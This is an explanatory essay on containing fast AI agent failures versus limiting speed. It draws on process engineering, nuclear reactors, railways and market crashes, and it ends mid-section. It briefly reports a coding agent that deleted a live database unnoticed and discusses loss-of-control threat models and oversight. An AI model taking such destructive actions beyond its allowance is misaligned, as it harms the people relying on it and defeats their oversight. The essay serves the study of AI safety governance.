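# Containing failures or limiting speed: two approaches to governing AI systems that fail quickly

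## What does it mean for an AI system to fail quickly, and what can be done about it?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools such as code, accounts and payments, rather than only producing text. Businesses and individuals now use agents to write and run software, operate websites and make purchases. An agent may complete many steps before a person looks at its work, and if something goes wrong in the meantime, it can carry on at machine speed. A fast failure is one whose harm becomes irreversible before people would normally detect it, decide what to do and act.

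The two broad responses are containment and speed limits. Containment limits how far the harm from a failure can spread, whatever caused the failure. It relies on actions that people can reverse, on monitoring, and on barriers, meaning technical or organisational obstacles between a fault and the harm it could cause. A speed limit slows either the actions of a system already in use or the development of more capable systems. Advocates of the two approaches sometimes misunderstand each other, partly because "speed" can refer to either of these and partly because some measures count as both containment and a speed limit.

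### How a failure unfolds

A failure begins with a fault, such as a misread instruction, a software bug or a stolen password. The first harm occurs when the system takes an action that damages someone's interests. A person or a monitoring program then detects the problem, someone with the authority to intervene decides to do so, and the harmful activity halts. The harm can become irreversible at any point during or after this sequence. People can still repair the damage if the activity halts before that point, but if the harm is irreversible before anyone detects it, even a perfect response only prevents further harm.

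Whether a failure counts as fast therefore depends on whether the damage becomes permanent before someone can notice and correct it. If an agent corrupts a company's records and the last clean backup expires after thirty days, the failure is fast for an office that checks its records every quarter. Deleting a file in a millisecond is not a fast failure if the owner can restore it the next morning. Process engineers likewise design systems to respond within the process safety time, which is the interval between a fault and a dangerous event.

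Some actions take effect almost immediately. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives the examples of sending emails to outsiders, making financial transactions, changing live databases and releasing code. The paper concludes that when an irreversible outcome would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, reviewing the action afterwards is not enough, and someone must be able to intervene while it is happening.

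The time from first harm to halt depends heavily on how people have set the system up, so the same model on the same task can fail differently under different settings. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, distinguished systems that stop after each task and wait for approval, systems that continue unless a supervisor steps in, and systems that nobody can correct until the task is over. Supervision still involves a delay, because the supervisor has to realise that the system is misbehaving and work out a remedy. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, similarly concluded from 695 publicly reported incidents that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends on how much the agent does between points of human involvement. In one incident, a company founder learned that a coding agent had deleted a live database only after the deletion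 was complete.

### The comparison with a car

A car's stopping distance consists of a thinking distance, which the car covers while the driver reacts, and a braking distance. Doubling the speed doubles the thinking distance and quadruples the braking distance. The AA's survey *Drivers overestimate stopping distances* (2026) reproduces the figures in Britain's Highway Code. At 20 mph a car travels 6 metres while the driver reacts and another 6 while braking, and at 40 mph the distances are 12 and 24 metres. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* compares AI to driving, arguing that even perfect brakes are not enough if events leave no time to react.

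The result also depends on the reaction time assumed for the driver. The Highway Code allows 0.67 seconds. A Transport Research Laboratory review of the evidence for the road safety charity Brake put the average at 1.5 seconds, which adds 25 metres at 70 mph. Highway engineers in the United States normally allow 2.5 seconds, which is enough for 90 per cent of drivers, according to a teaching page from the University of Idaho. On that assumption, reaction accounts for more than half of the stopping distance at 30 mph, or about 110 of 197 feet in the Texas transport department's design table. Plans for supervising AI agents also assume a reaction time, often without stating it. An organisation that counts on an alert operator with the right screen open will underestimate how much an agent can do before the operator reacts.

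For an agent, the time it takes people to detect a failure and decide to act corresponds to a driver's thinking distance, and the time it takes to halt the agent corresponds to braking distance. The halt may take seconds if revoking one password is enough, but it may also take much longer. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how to interrupt AI systems, Perez (2026) notes that several parties may share control of an agent, so stopping it at one point can leave the activity running elsewhere.

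Cheshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Stopping distances* repeats the Highway Code's advice to drive at a speed that lets you stop well within the distance you can see to be clear. A driver can meet that standard by slowing down, reacting sooner, fitting better brakes or keeping more clear road ahead. In AI, a speed limit on actions corresponds to slowing down, and containment corresponds to the other three. The two approaches interact, as Scharre's discussion of self-driving cars illustrates. A steering wheel gives an inattentive person in dense motorway traffic only "the illusion of control", but it might add real safety in a slow car with an attentive supervisor.

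An agent may do damage with its first wrong action and with every one after that, whereas a car heading for a wall does no damage until it hits the wall. The loss from an agent can therefore grow throughout the thinking distance.

### Two kinds of speed

AI Impacts, a research group, distinguishes several claims about speed, and two of them dominate this debate. The first is that AI systems act much faster than the people they replace. An operator, a security team or a bank may then have only seconds to hours to react. The second is that more capable AI systems arrive much faster than earlier technologies of similar importance did. In this case researchers, companies and governments have weeks to years to test models, build defences and write rules.

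How fast an AI system acts and how fast AI development moves are separate matters. A trading program can act in microseconds and stay unchanged for a decade, while a laboratory can release a new model every few months that is far more capable than the last but no faster. The two kinds of speed also call for different remedies. When the heads of several AI companies backed a slower pace of development in September 2026, Perez observed that their proposals left open how anyone would stop a system already in operation.

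The argument for slowing development is that safety work has a speed of its own. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* states it simply: safety progress takes time, and this remains true even if AI systems do most of the work. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express the worry as a gap,

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control for the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. If capability grows faster than control, the gap widens. Sienicki and Sienicki are careful about how much this establishes. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, and a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, since existing safeguards may still have a margin. AI Impacts adds a counterargument: AI will probably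 speed up the detection of risks and the response to them, as well as the risks.

The two speeds would no longer be distinct if a system could make itself far more capable within days. Luuk (2026) examines that scenario in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, defining fast as minutes to a couple of weeks and slow as months to years. Luuk argues that many such advances would be slow because they require physical experiments, but accepts that purely digital ones could be fast.

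### What containment and speed limits cover

Luuk describes containment in terms of the actions a system may take and its "blast radius", the overall impact it can have. An opinion piece in CyberScoop similarly proposes letting AI operate freely inside boundaries set by people, and contrasts this with halting progress. On both accounts, developers can make the system as capable as they are able to, provided its reach is limited.

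Speed limits on actions include caps on how many operations an agent may perform per minute and compulsory delays before important ones. Speed limits on development include pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI without stopping it. They also include set waiting periods after training, during which a company may not use a new model to improve later models, and compute caps, which limit the share or amount of computing power a company may spend on making models more capable. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* also mentions blunter measures, including moratoriums on data centres and six-month pauses in training.

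A rate limit on actions belongs partly to each approach. It limits speed because the agent does less per minute, and it contains failures because the harm in any period cannot exceed the number of permitted actions multiplied by the most harm each can do. Luuk is therefore consistent in recommending rate limits and mandatory delays while opposing making limits on intelligence the priority. The two approaches disagree more sharply about development.

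### How much a failure costs

A simple relation connects these measures. The loss equals the rate of harm times the time until the halt, capped by what the system can reach, less what people can recover:

L = (1 − s) × min(r × T, C)

Here r is the harm per minute, T the number of minutes from first harm to halt, C the most damage the system could do if nobody stopped it, and s the share of the damage that people can later recover. Scharre's concept of a weapon's "damage potential" is a close precedent. Damage potential depends on how hazardous the task is, how quickly the weapon engages targets, how long correction takes, how far the weapon can reach and how much ammunition it carries. Ammunition corresponds to C, since the weapon stops when it runs out even if nobody intervenes.

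In an invented example, an agent that pays a company's suppliers develops a fault and makes 60 wrong payments of $1,000 every minute. The company takes 5 minutes to detect the problem, 10 to decide what to do and 1 to halt the agent. The table shows the loss with no protective measure and with each of four measures on its own.

| Measure | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 × 16 minutes | $960,000 |
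| Half the speed | $30,000 × 16 minutes | $480,000 |
| Automatic halt after one minute | $60,000 × 1 minute | $60,000 |
| Spending cap of $50,000 | Cap reached after 50 seconds | $50,000 |
| Recovery of 80 per cent | 20 per cent of $960,000 | $192,000 |

Halving the speed reduces the loss least in this example, but the ranking depends on the numbers chosen. To match the automatic halt by slowing alone, the company would have to run the agent at one sixteenth of its speed, or fewer than four payments a minute. Slowing may also help less than the table suggests. If the alarm sounds after 300 wrong payments rather than after 5 minutes, then at half speed it takes 10 minutes to sound, the whole episode lasts 21 minutes, and the loss is $630,000. However, slowing the agent is the only one of the four measures that doesn't require anyone to work out in advance which payments might be wrong, how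 much the agent should spend or how to get the money back.

One limit of this relation is that it assumes harm arrives at a steady rate. If the agent sends the whole $960,000 in a single transfer, halving its speed helps only if that delays the transfer. Identical copies add to the risk because, as Scharre warns, a flaw in one is likely to exist in all of them. A company with 100 such agents, each capped at $50,000, could still lose $5 million. Many harms, such as a leak of medical records, also have no agreed price and no recoverable share.

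### The price on an ordinary day

Each measure also has drawbacks when nothing goes wrong. At half speed, every batch of correct payments takes twice as long. The automatic halt is a circuit breaker, a rule that stops activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, and it will sometimes stop legitimate business. An agent making correct payments at the same pace would also hit the spending cap after 50 seconds and then wait for a person to raise it. Recovery usually requires either holding the money back for a while, which suppliers will notice, or buying insurance.

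Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue more generally that oversight can undermine the main attraction of an agent, which is that it works without supervision. They also doubt that less burdensome measures will always be available. An emergency shutdown needs a trigger specified in advance, and a rollback needs a safe state to return to, which may not exist once an agent has done something irreversible. Luuk expects commercial pressure to erode approval steps that add delay, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* warns that a bottleneck gives organisations a reason to oversee less. It proposes holding back only the actions that depend on the one awaiting approval and letting the others proceed.

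A speed limit on development has a different kind of drawback. It delays the benefits of more capable systems, possibly including better tools for defence. It postpones systems that may act faster and reach further, which gives people longer to shorten the time to a halt, lower the caps and improve recovery, but it changes none of the terms in the relation for an agent already at work. Can people make those protections dependable for each new generation of AI at the current pace of development, or only if new generations come more slowly?

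## How do engineers protect against processes that outrun human reaction?

Engineers in the chemical, nuclear and railway industries have long dealt with processes that can go wrong faster than people can respond. They rarely treat slowing a process and containing its failures as alternatives. They usually start by working out how much time a fault leaves them, then ask which protections can act within that time.

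### How much time a fault leaves

Process safety time is the time between a fault and the hazardous event that would follow if the safety function did nothing, according to *Process Safety Time*, a definition from EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment. Detection, decision and action must all fit within that time, even under worst-case conditions. In practice, engineers often measure from when an alarm sounds or an automatic shutdown triggers, because they may not know when the original fault occurred.

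Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate the time by dividing the remaining margin by the speed at which the process is using it up:

process safety time = (value at the hazard − value at the alarm) ÷ rate of change

One example is a gas compressor with an alarm at 80°C and a design limit of 120°C. If the temperature rose by 10 degrees a minute, the operators would have four minutes to respond. Engineers could give them more time by setting the alarm lower, but a setting closer to the compressor's normal temperature of 62°C would cause more false alarms. They could also install equipment that tolerates more heat, or slow the temperature rise.

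Four minutes is not enough time for a person to respond. Industry guidance allows an operator 20 to 30 minutes to deal with a safety alarm, while American highway engineers allow a driver 2.5 seconds to react. The operator needs longer mainly because he has to work out what is wrong, whereas a driver can see the obstacle. In 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded in the control room of DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas. As Perez recounts, the staff blamed a familiar problem with water in the pipes. The actual cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

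Akintoye and Harrow simulated three faults in a column that separates xylene, an industrial chemical. One overheated the compressor, another raised the pressure in the column, and the third drained the liquid from its base. Because each fault left well under 20 minutes to respond, Akintoye and Harrow concluded that an alarm with a human response could not count as protection, which leaves automatic equipment.

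Automatic equipment also needs a margin. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, discusses a common rule of thumb that an automatic shutdown should take less than half the process safety time. Valves stick and sensors become coated with deposits, so a system that worked in time when new may later be too slow. A response time that grows by 7 per cent a year roughly doubles in ten years, which would use up the whole margin. Dearden considers the rule somewhat arbitrary, since an electrical switch that barely ages needs less margin than a valve that handles dirty fluids.

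### What several barriers achieve together

Engineers don't rely on a single barrier if the possible accident is serious. The standard method for deciding how many they need is layer of protection analysis, and Purdue University's *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) Participant Training* sets out typical figures. A control system fails about once in ten years. An operator who receives an alarm fails to deal with it one time in 10, and a relief valve, which lets out excess pressure, fails one time in 100. An accident requires all of these failures together:

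0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

The plant can therefore expect one such accident in 10,000 years. At that rate, a company with 1,000 similar installations would still expect one every ten years.

Under the Purdue rules, an operator counts as a barrier only if they have about 20 minutes to respond. If the same fault leaves five minutes, the operator no longer counts, and the expected interval falls from 10,000 years to 1,000. Slowing the process can therefore allow the operator to count as a barrier again.

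The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, as Primatech's *Layers of Protection Analysis* points out. Analysts must not count the operator twice, or count equipment from the control loop whose failure started the trouble. Suppose that in one fault out of every 100, a single cause disables both the operator's alarm and the relief valve, which is known as a common-cause failure. The expected interval then falls from 10,000 years to about 900, even though each barrier looks as reliable as before.

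A deliberate attack can have the same effect, because someone who can both cause a fault and disable the response to it makes the multiplication meaningless. Perez describes malware, later named Triton, that investigators found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. Its makers designed it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state, in which the stopped plant does no further harm. The staff discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

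At the Buncefield oil depot in England in December 2005, two barriers failed during the same delivery of petrol. A faulty level sensor kept the high-level alarm from sounding, and then a separate switch failed to shut off the flow. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded. *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident* (Elliott, 2016) reports that 250,000 litres spilled, 20 tanks were engulfed, and 40 people were injured, with no deaths.

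### Removing the hazard

All of these barriers leave the hazard in place. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz argued that designers should first try to remove it, which engineers call inherently safer design. He developed the idea after a 1974 explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, and summed it up a few years later in the title of a lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". The American Institute of Chemical Engineers gives the everyday example of a village on high ground, which needs no flood walls.

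Kletz's *Inherently Safer Plants* describes several ways to protect against such processes. A plant can hold less of a dangerous material, replace it with a safer one, or use it in a milder form or under milder conditions. Designers can also choose equipment and reactions so that a fault has little effect. For example, a waterworks that controls acidity with sulphuric acid can add too much. If it uses carbon dioxide instead, any excess doesn't dissolve, so the same mistake is harmless and nobody has to detect it.

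Kletz's main example of holding less is Bhopal in India, where a pesticide plant leaked methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical, in 1984. The plant made the chemical in one step and used it in another, so storing it was convenient but not essential. If the plant had used the chemical as it was made, according to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*, a broken pipe could have released a few kilograms at most, compared with a hundred tons from the storage tank. Holding less lowers C in the previous section's relation, the most damage a system can do if nobody stops it. This protects people however fast the leak is and however slowly they react.

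Kletz also distinguished inherent safety from passive safety. A water spray is active, because someone or something has to turn it on. Fire insulation is passive, because it needs no trigger, but it can fall off, or maintenance workers can remove it and forget to put it back. A material that doesn't burn is inherently safer, because it needs neither the spray nor the insulation.

Kletz called these methods aims rather than panaceas, and new equipment can introduce its own hazards. Companies were slow to adopt the methods even when a safer design was cheaper. For example, a compact rotating device could halve the cost of distillation equipment, but few managers wanted to risk delaying a whole project to save a small share of its total cost.

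### Reactors and the speed of a chain reaction

Nuclear reactors show how much can depend on the speed of a process. In a reactor, neutrons split uranium nuclei, which release more neutrons, which split more nuclei. Engineers write k for the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Power is steady when k equals 1 and grows exponentially when k is above 1. For small disturbances the growth has a period of

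T = ℓ ÷ (k − 1)

where ℓ is the average time from one generation to the next. In each period, power grows by a factor of about 2.72.

Most neutrons are prompt, which means that they appear at the moment a nucleus splits. In uranium-235 the other 0.65 per cent are delayed. They come from fragments of the split nuclei, on average about 13 seconds later. *CANDU Fundamentals* (2004), a training text on Canadian reactors, takes 0.001 seconds as the prompt generation time and calculates the overall average:

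ℓ = 0.9935 × 0.001 + 0.0065 × 13 ≈ 0.085 seconds

A small minority of neutrons thus makes the average generation 85 times longer. The table shows how this affects a disturbance that raises k from 1 to 1.001. It includes two shorter prompt times from *Nuclear Reactor Theory IV*, lecture notes from Brigham Young University.

| Neutrons counted | Generation time | Period | Growth in one second |
|---|---|---|---|
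| Prompt only, shorter BYU figure | 0.0001 s | 0.1 s | about 22,000-fold |
| Prompt only, longer BYU figure | 0.00021 s | 0.21 s | about 117-fold |
| Prompt only, CANDU figure | 0.001 s | 1 s | 2.7-fold |
| Prompt and delayed | 0.085 s | 85 s | 1.2 per cent |

The figures for prompt neutrons differ by a factor of ten, partly because reactor designs differ. The last row would be almost the same with any of them, because delayed neutrons account for almost all of the 0.085 seconds.

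The 85 seconds is an approximation. *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons*, a section of a US Department of Energy (DOE) handbook, lists six groups of fragments that produce delayed neutrons, with half-lives from 0.23 to 55.7 seconds. While power is rising, the slowest groups lag behind and contribute less than their share. Solving the standard equation with all six groups gives a period of about 55 seconds once the rise has settled. Delayed neutrons therefore lengthen the response time from between a tenth of a second and a second to about a minute, which gives control equipment time to work.

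This holds only for small disturbances. If k exceeds 1 by more than about 0.0065, the reactor becomes prompt critical, meaning that prompt neutrons can sustain the growth without the delayed ones. DOE's *Stable Period Equation* (1993) warns that power could then rise by several thousand per cent in less than a second. Even very fast shutdown systems need about a second to take effect, according to *CANDU Fundamentals*, so none could prevent severe damage. In normal operation, engineers never let a reactor come near this condition. By choosing to stay within the range where delayed neutrons govern the reaction, they in effect limit its speed.

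### Chernobyl and Three Mile Island

At Chernobyl in April 1986, the reactor left that range, and its shutdown system was much too slow to bring it back. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a revised account by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, reports that the emergency rods took 18 seconds to enter the core fully, slowed by the water in their narrow channels. As the rods began to move, their graphite sections pushed water out of the lower core, which could briefly speed up the reaction.

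At Chernobyl, an operator pressed the shutdown button at 01:23:40, and the alarms for rapidly rising power came on three seconds later, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International. The control rods stopped before they reached the bottom. *CANDU Fundamentals* estimates that power reached 100 times its normal maximum in less than two seconds. The IAEA's advisers thought the shutdown itself might have been the decisive factor, though they listed other weaknesses that could have led to almost the same accident.

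The reactor also had no containment building around the whole system. Separate enclosures surrounded its parts. The enclosure around the core could withstand the steam from about two burst fuel channels. If more burst at once, the pressure would lift the 2,000-tonne cover plate and tear open the remaining channels.

Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a full containment building. In March 1979 one of its reactors lost cooling water and about half of the core melted. According to the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, the building stayed intact and held almost all of the radioactive material. The US Department of Energy puts the average dose for the roughly 2 million people nearby at about 1 millirem, compared with 100 to 125 millirem a year from natural background radiation.

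The US government page *Nuclear Incidents* concludes that a containment building would have made Chernobyl much less severe. That is plausible, but Three Mile Island doesn't prove it. The core there melted after a loss of coolant, whereas Chernobyl's exploded within seconds, and a building that survives a meltdown might not survive such an explosion. The two cases do show that containment can work after every attempt to save the reactor has failed, if the building was designed for that kind of accident.

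### Trains, brakes and the distance between them

On a railway, speed and stopping distance are inseparable. For a train that brakes at a steady rate a from speed v, the braking distance is

d = v² ÷ 2a

A train that slows by 0.5 metres per second every second needs 400 metres to stop from 72 km/h and 1,600 metres from 144 km/h. Better brakes can shorten these distances, but only to the limit set by the grip of steel wheels on steel rails.

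Early railway rules also had to allow for braking distance. Perez found that London's Metropolitan Railway in 1898 required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, or about 1,200 metres, and place small explosive charges on the rails. The driver of any following train would hear them go off and know to stop. At the braking rate above, a train travelling at 72 km/h could stop well within that distance, but one travelling at 144 km/h would need another 400 metres. A rule book from 1933 kept the same distances, but as trains became faster, guards would have had to walk further than they had time for. Railways turned to radios, lineside telephones and a wire clip that connects the two rails and automatically sets the signals behind the train to danger.

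Signals normally admit only one train at a time to each stretch of track, so trains must be spaced far enough apart to stop from the highest permitted speed with the brakes they have. From 1889 British authorities could require passenger trains to have continuous brakes that applied automatically, and the United States imposed a similar duty on interstate railways in 1893. To run trains faster, a railway has to improve the brakes or space the trains farther apart, and wider spacing means fewer trains an hour. If it only raised the speed limit, trains might not have enough room to stop.

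### Why stopping can be dangerous

Stopping a machine can be dangerous, because many industrial processes keep heat, pressure and reacting chemicals in balance only while they are running. In their simulation of the xylene column, Akintoye and Harrow raised the pressure toward its limit by closing one valve at the top, which trapped the vapour while the column still held hot liquid. An operator who closed that valve to stop the flow could start an accident. The shutdown that the Purdue course proposes for a similar column cuts the fuel to the heater, which removes the source of the pressure first.

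Chemical plants need what Perez calls a sequenced shutdown, in which trained staff and automatic systems stop each part in a set order. Machinery standards similarly distinguish between cutting the power at once and bringing the machine to a controlled halt first. Designers can also arrange valves so that a loss of power or signal moves the plant toward its safe state. After a 2012 fire at a Chevron refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one. The rule addresses delays in deciding to stop, which better valves can't fix.

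Engineers may also have more to do after the main process stops. According to Kletz, a reactor usually still produces heat at about 6 per cent of full power after its chain reaction ends. At Three Mile Island the layout of the pipes trapped steam and blocked the natural circulation that might have carried this heat away. Later designs can remove heat equal to 25 per cent of full power without pumps. Similarly, a passenger who pulls the alarm between stations on a current train alerts the driver, who may carry on to the next platform because passengers can get out safely there.

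### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that better barriers could solve the problem in every industry. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of work on Three Mile Island, he argued that systems with two properties will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. The other is tight coupling, meaning that steps follow each other quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack to pause or improvise.

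A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its staff have time to sort out a surprising failure. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers can predict how trouble will spread. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow added that safety devices can increase the danger, because each brings more parts and more interactions. Such systems are also hard to organise, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate, while tight coupling requires strict procedures and central control. Perrow recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but thought that chemical plants could be improved enough to tolerate.

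Chernobyl supports part of this account. At low power, an operator might have to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour. The computer that calculated a crucial safety margin stood about 50 metres from the controls and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result. The operators did not know how that margin affected the danger of a runaway reaction. But engineers had already found the fault in the shutdown rods at another plant in 1983. The chief designer told other plants about it and promised changes, but never made them. That looks more like a failure to act on a known problem than an unforeseeable combination of faults.

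Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because complexity and coupling have no agreed measure and major accidents are rare. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) pairs the theory with research on high reliability organisations, which studies how some institutions run hazardous operations with very few accidents. Even if Perrow was too pessimistic, the idea of coupling explains why a speed limit, unlike an extra barrier, can give people more time between steps and so a chance to understand a failure that no designer anticipated.

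The engineer Nancy Leveson objects to picturing an accident as a chain of failures that one good barrier would have broken. She argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents also happen when every part works as specified. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999. Most likely, its software registered a jolt from the unfolding legs as contact with the ground and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The sensors and software met their specifications, but nobody had specified that the software should ignore that jolt.

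Leveson also questions whether barriers are as independent as they appear. At Bhopal, several safeguards were out of service or inadequate at the same time, which would be very unlikely if they had failed independently. Leveson traces these failures to shared causes such as pressure to cut costs. An analyst who checks only whether two devices share a sensor or a power supply would not notice that a manager had postponed maintenance on both.

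Leveson instead treats safety as a problem of control. People and equipment at every level, from the valve to the regulator, have to keep the process within safe limits, and they need feedback on whether they are succeeding. Elliott applied an accident analysis method from this school to Buncefield and found problems beyond the two failed devices. The operators had expected an overflow to cause a fire inside the bund, the wall around the tanks, and did not consider even such a fire a major accident. They had not prepared for a huge explosion that set many tanks alight at once.

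Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft has crashed because its software failed to meet its safety requirements. Investigators instead trace accidents to requirements that overlooked a danger. Before the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not properly addressed how the flight software could respond to one faulty sensor.

Calculations about barriers are still useful, since a relief valve that works 99 times in 100 does prevent explosions. But the figure of 10,000 years covers only the accidents that the analysts thought of and assumes that someone keeps maintaining the barriers, so the true interval may be much shorter.

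### How engineers combine the two approaches

The time available largely determines what engineers do. If there are 20 minutes or more to respond, they can rely on an operator. If there is less time, they install an automatic shutdown. If even that would be too slow, they have to slow the process, reduce the amount of dangerous material or rule out the condition entirely, as they do with prompt criticality. Speed limits in these industries exist mainly to leave enough time to stop the process. Engineers add containment because the stop may fail, or may come in time and still leave something dangerous behind. They need both speed limits and containment, since a reactor can melt without becoming prompt critical, and no containment building can withstand every possible explosion.

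## What happened when financial markets tried both approaches?

Financial regulators have extensive experience with software that acts faster than people. Computers place and match most orders on modern stock and futures exchanges, and a fault can affect thousands of prices before anyone understands it. Exchanges have mainly responded with containment, such as trading halts, price limits and rules for cancelling trades, though a few have also slowed trading.

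### Thirteen minutes in May 2010

On 6 May 2010, prices were already unstable when a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. in New York. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the account that the two US market regulators published later that year.

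The 9 per cent rule limited the program's speed only relative to other traders', so the program sold faster when they became more active. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined net position of high-frequency traders and other short-term intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so they could absorb only a small part of the sale. By 2:45:28, standing orders to buy had fallen below 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of that morning's level.

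At that moment an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The rule guards against chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders but could not trade. The exchange then reopened with an auction, as it does every morning. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange's owner, said the price was 1,056.75 at the reopening and rose to 1,097 within three minutes.

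CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, credited the pause with the recovery. It has an interest in that conclusion, but the timing supports it. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, so prices recovered without anyone stopping the original seller. Five seconds is too short for a person to diagnose anything, but it gave other traders' software time to place new orders. An official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the committee warned five seconds might be too short after major news.

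The pause covered only futures, so shares kept trading, and there were almost no buyers for many individual shares. Some dealers had entered "stub quotes", placeholder prices that met their duty to quote but that they never expected anyone to accept. SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* explains that these could be as low as a penny or as high as $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

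The stock exchanges also had a rule for halting the whole market, but it required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9 per cent. Even a 10 per cent fall would not have triggered a halt. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) shows that the rules allowed no halt at that level after 2:30 p.m., and the big sale began at 2:32.

### Deciding which trades to undo

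That left the exchanges to repair the damage afterwards. Their rules let them cancel "clearly erroneous" trades and gave them some freedom to choose how far from the normal price a trade had to be to qualify. They set the threshold at 60 per cent, so an investor who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, while one who had sold the same share for $17 did not.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, concluded that this unclear process had added to the confusion. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010) approved thresholds that exchanges would fix in advance. If trades in 20 or more securities went wrong together, for example, the exchanges would cancel trades priced at least 30 per cent away from a reference price. Fixing the percentage in advance removes the time spent agreeing on one, which BATS,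 one of the exchanges, told the SEC had caused the delay on 6 May.

Cancelling a trade can also cause harm. Several firms pointed out that a trader often buys one asset and sells another to balance the risk. If an exchange cancels only one of these trades, the trader is exposed to a risk they thought they had covered, and may not find out for some time. These firms wanted exchanges to correct the price and let the trade stand. The SEC kept cancellation, normally with a decision within 30 minutes of detection. Even this limited form of reversal depends on unusual conditions: exchanges record each trade, and both sides have agreed to common rules.

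### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The function divided a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped when it had traded enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted the shares and did not retest the rest of the function.

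In late July 2012, a Knight technician installed new software on seven of eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on the old function, so the same instruction ran the new software on seven servers and the old function on the eighth. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that named the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

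When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders without counting what it had already traded. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, an average of nearly 1,500 a second. Senior staff noticed at the open that a large position was building up. But Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and its engineers looked for the cause while the system went on trading. They also removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse.

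A working limit could have stopped the trading long before anyone found the cause. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but had not connected the limit to a system that could block orders. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. At the average pace of this trading, the total would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

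US rules already required such a limit. Since 2011, the SEC's market access rule had required brokers to automatically reject mistaken orders, and orders beyond a preset credit or capital limit, before they reached an exchange. Knight's staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied, but they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without considering what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. In October 2011, one of Knight's desks had already lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on leftover test data. Knight fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

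The exchanges could have spared Knight much of the loss by cancelling its trades. They found irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. Knight wanted more cancellations, but the SEC refused to depart from its new rules, according to a newspaper report cited in Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial* (2012). The refusal protected everyone who had traded with Knight in good faith and left the loss with the firm that had caused it. The rules' fixed thresholds had made cancellation predictable after 2010, but they also prevented most of this failure from being reversed.

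### Price limits for single shares

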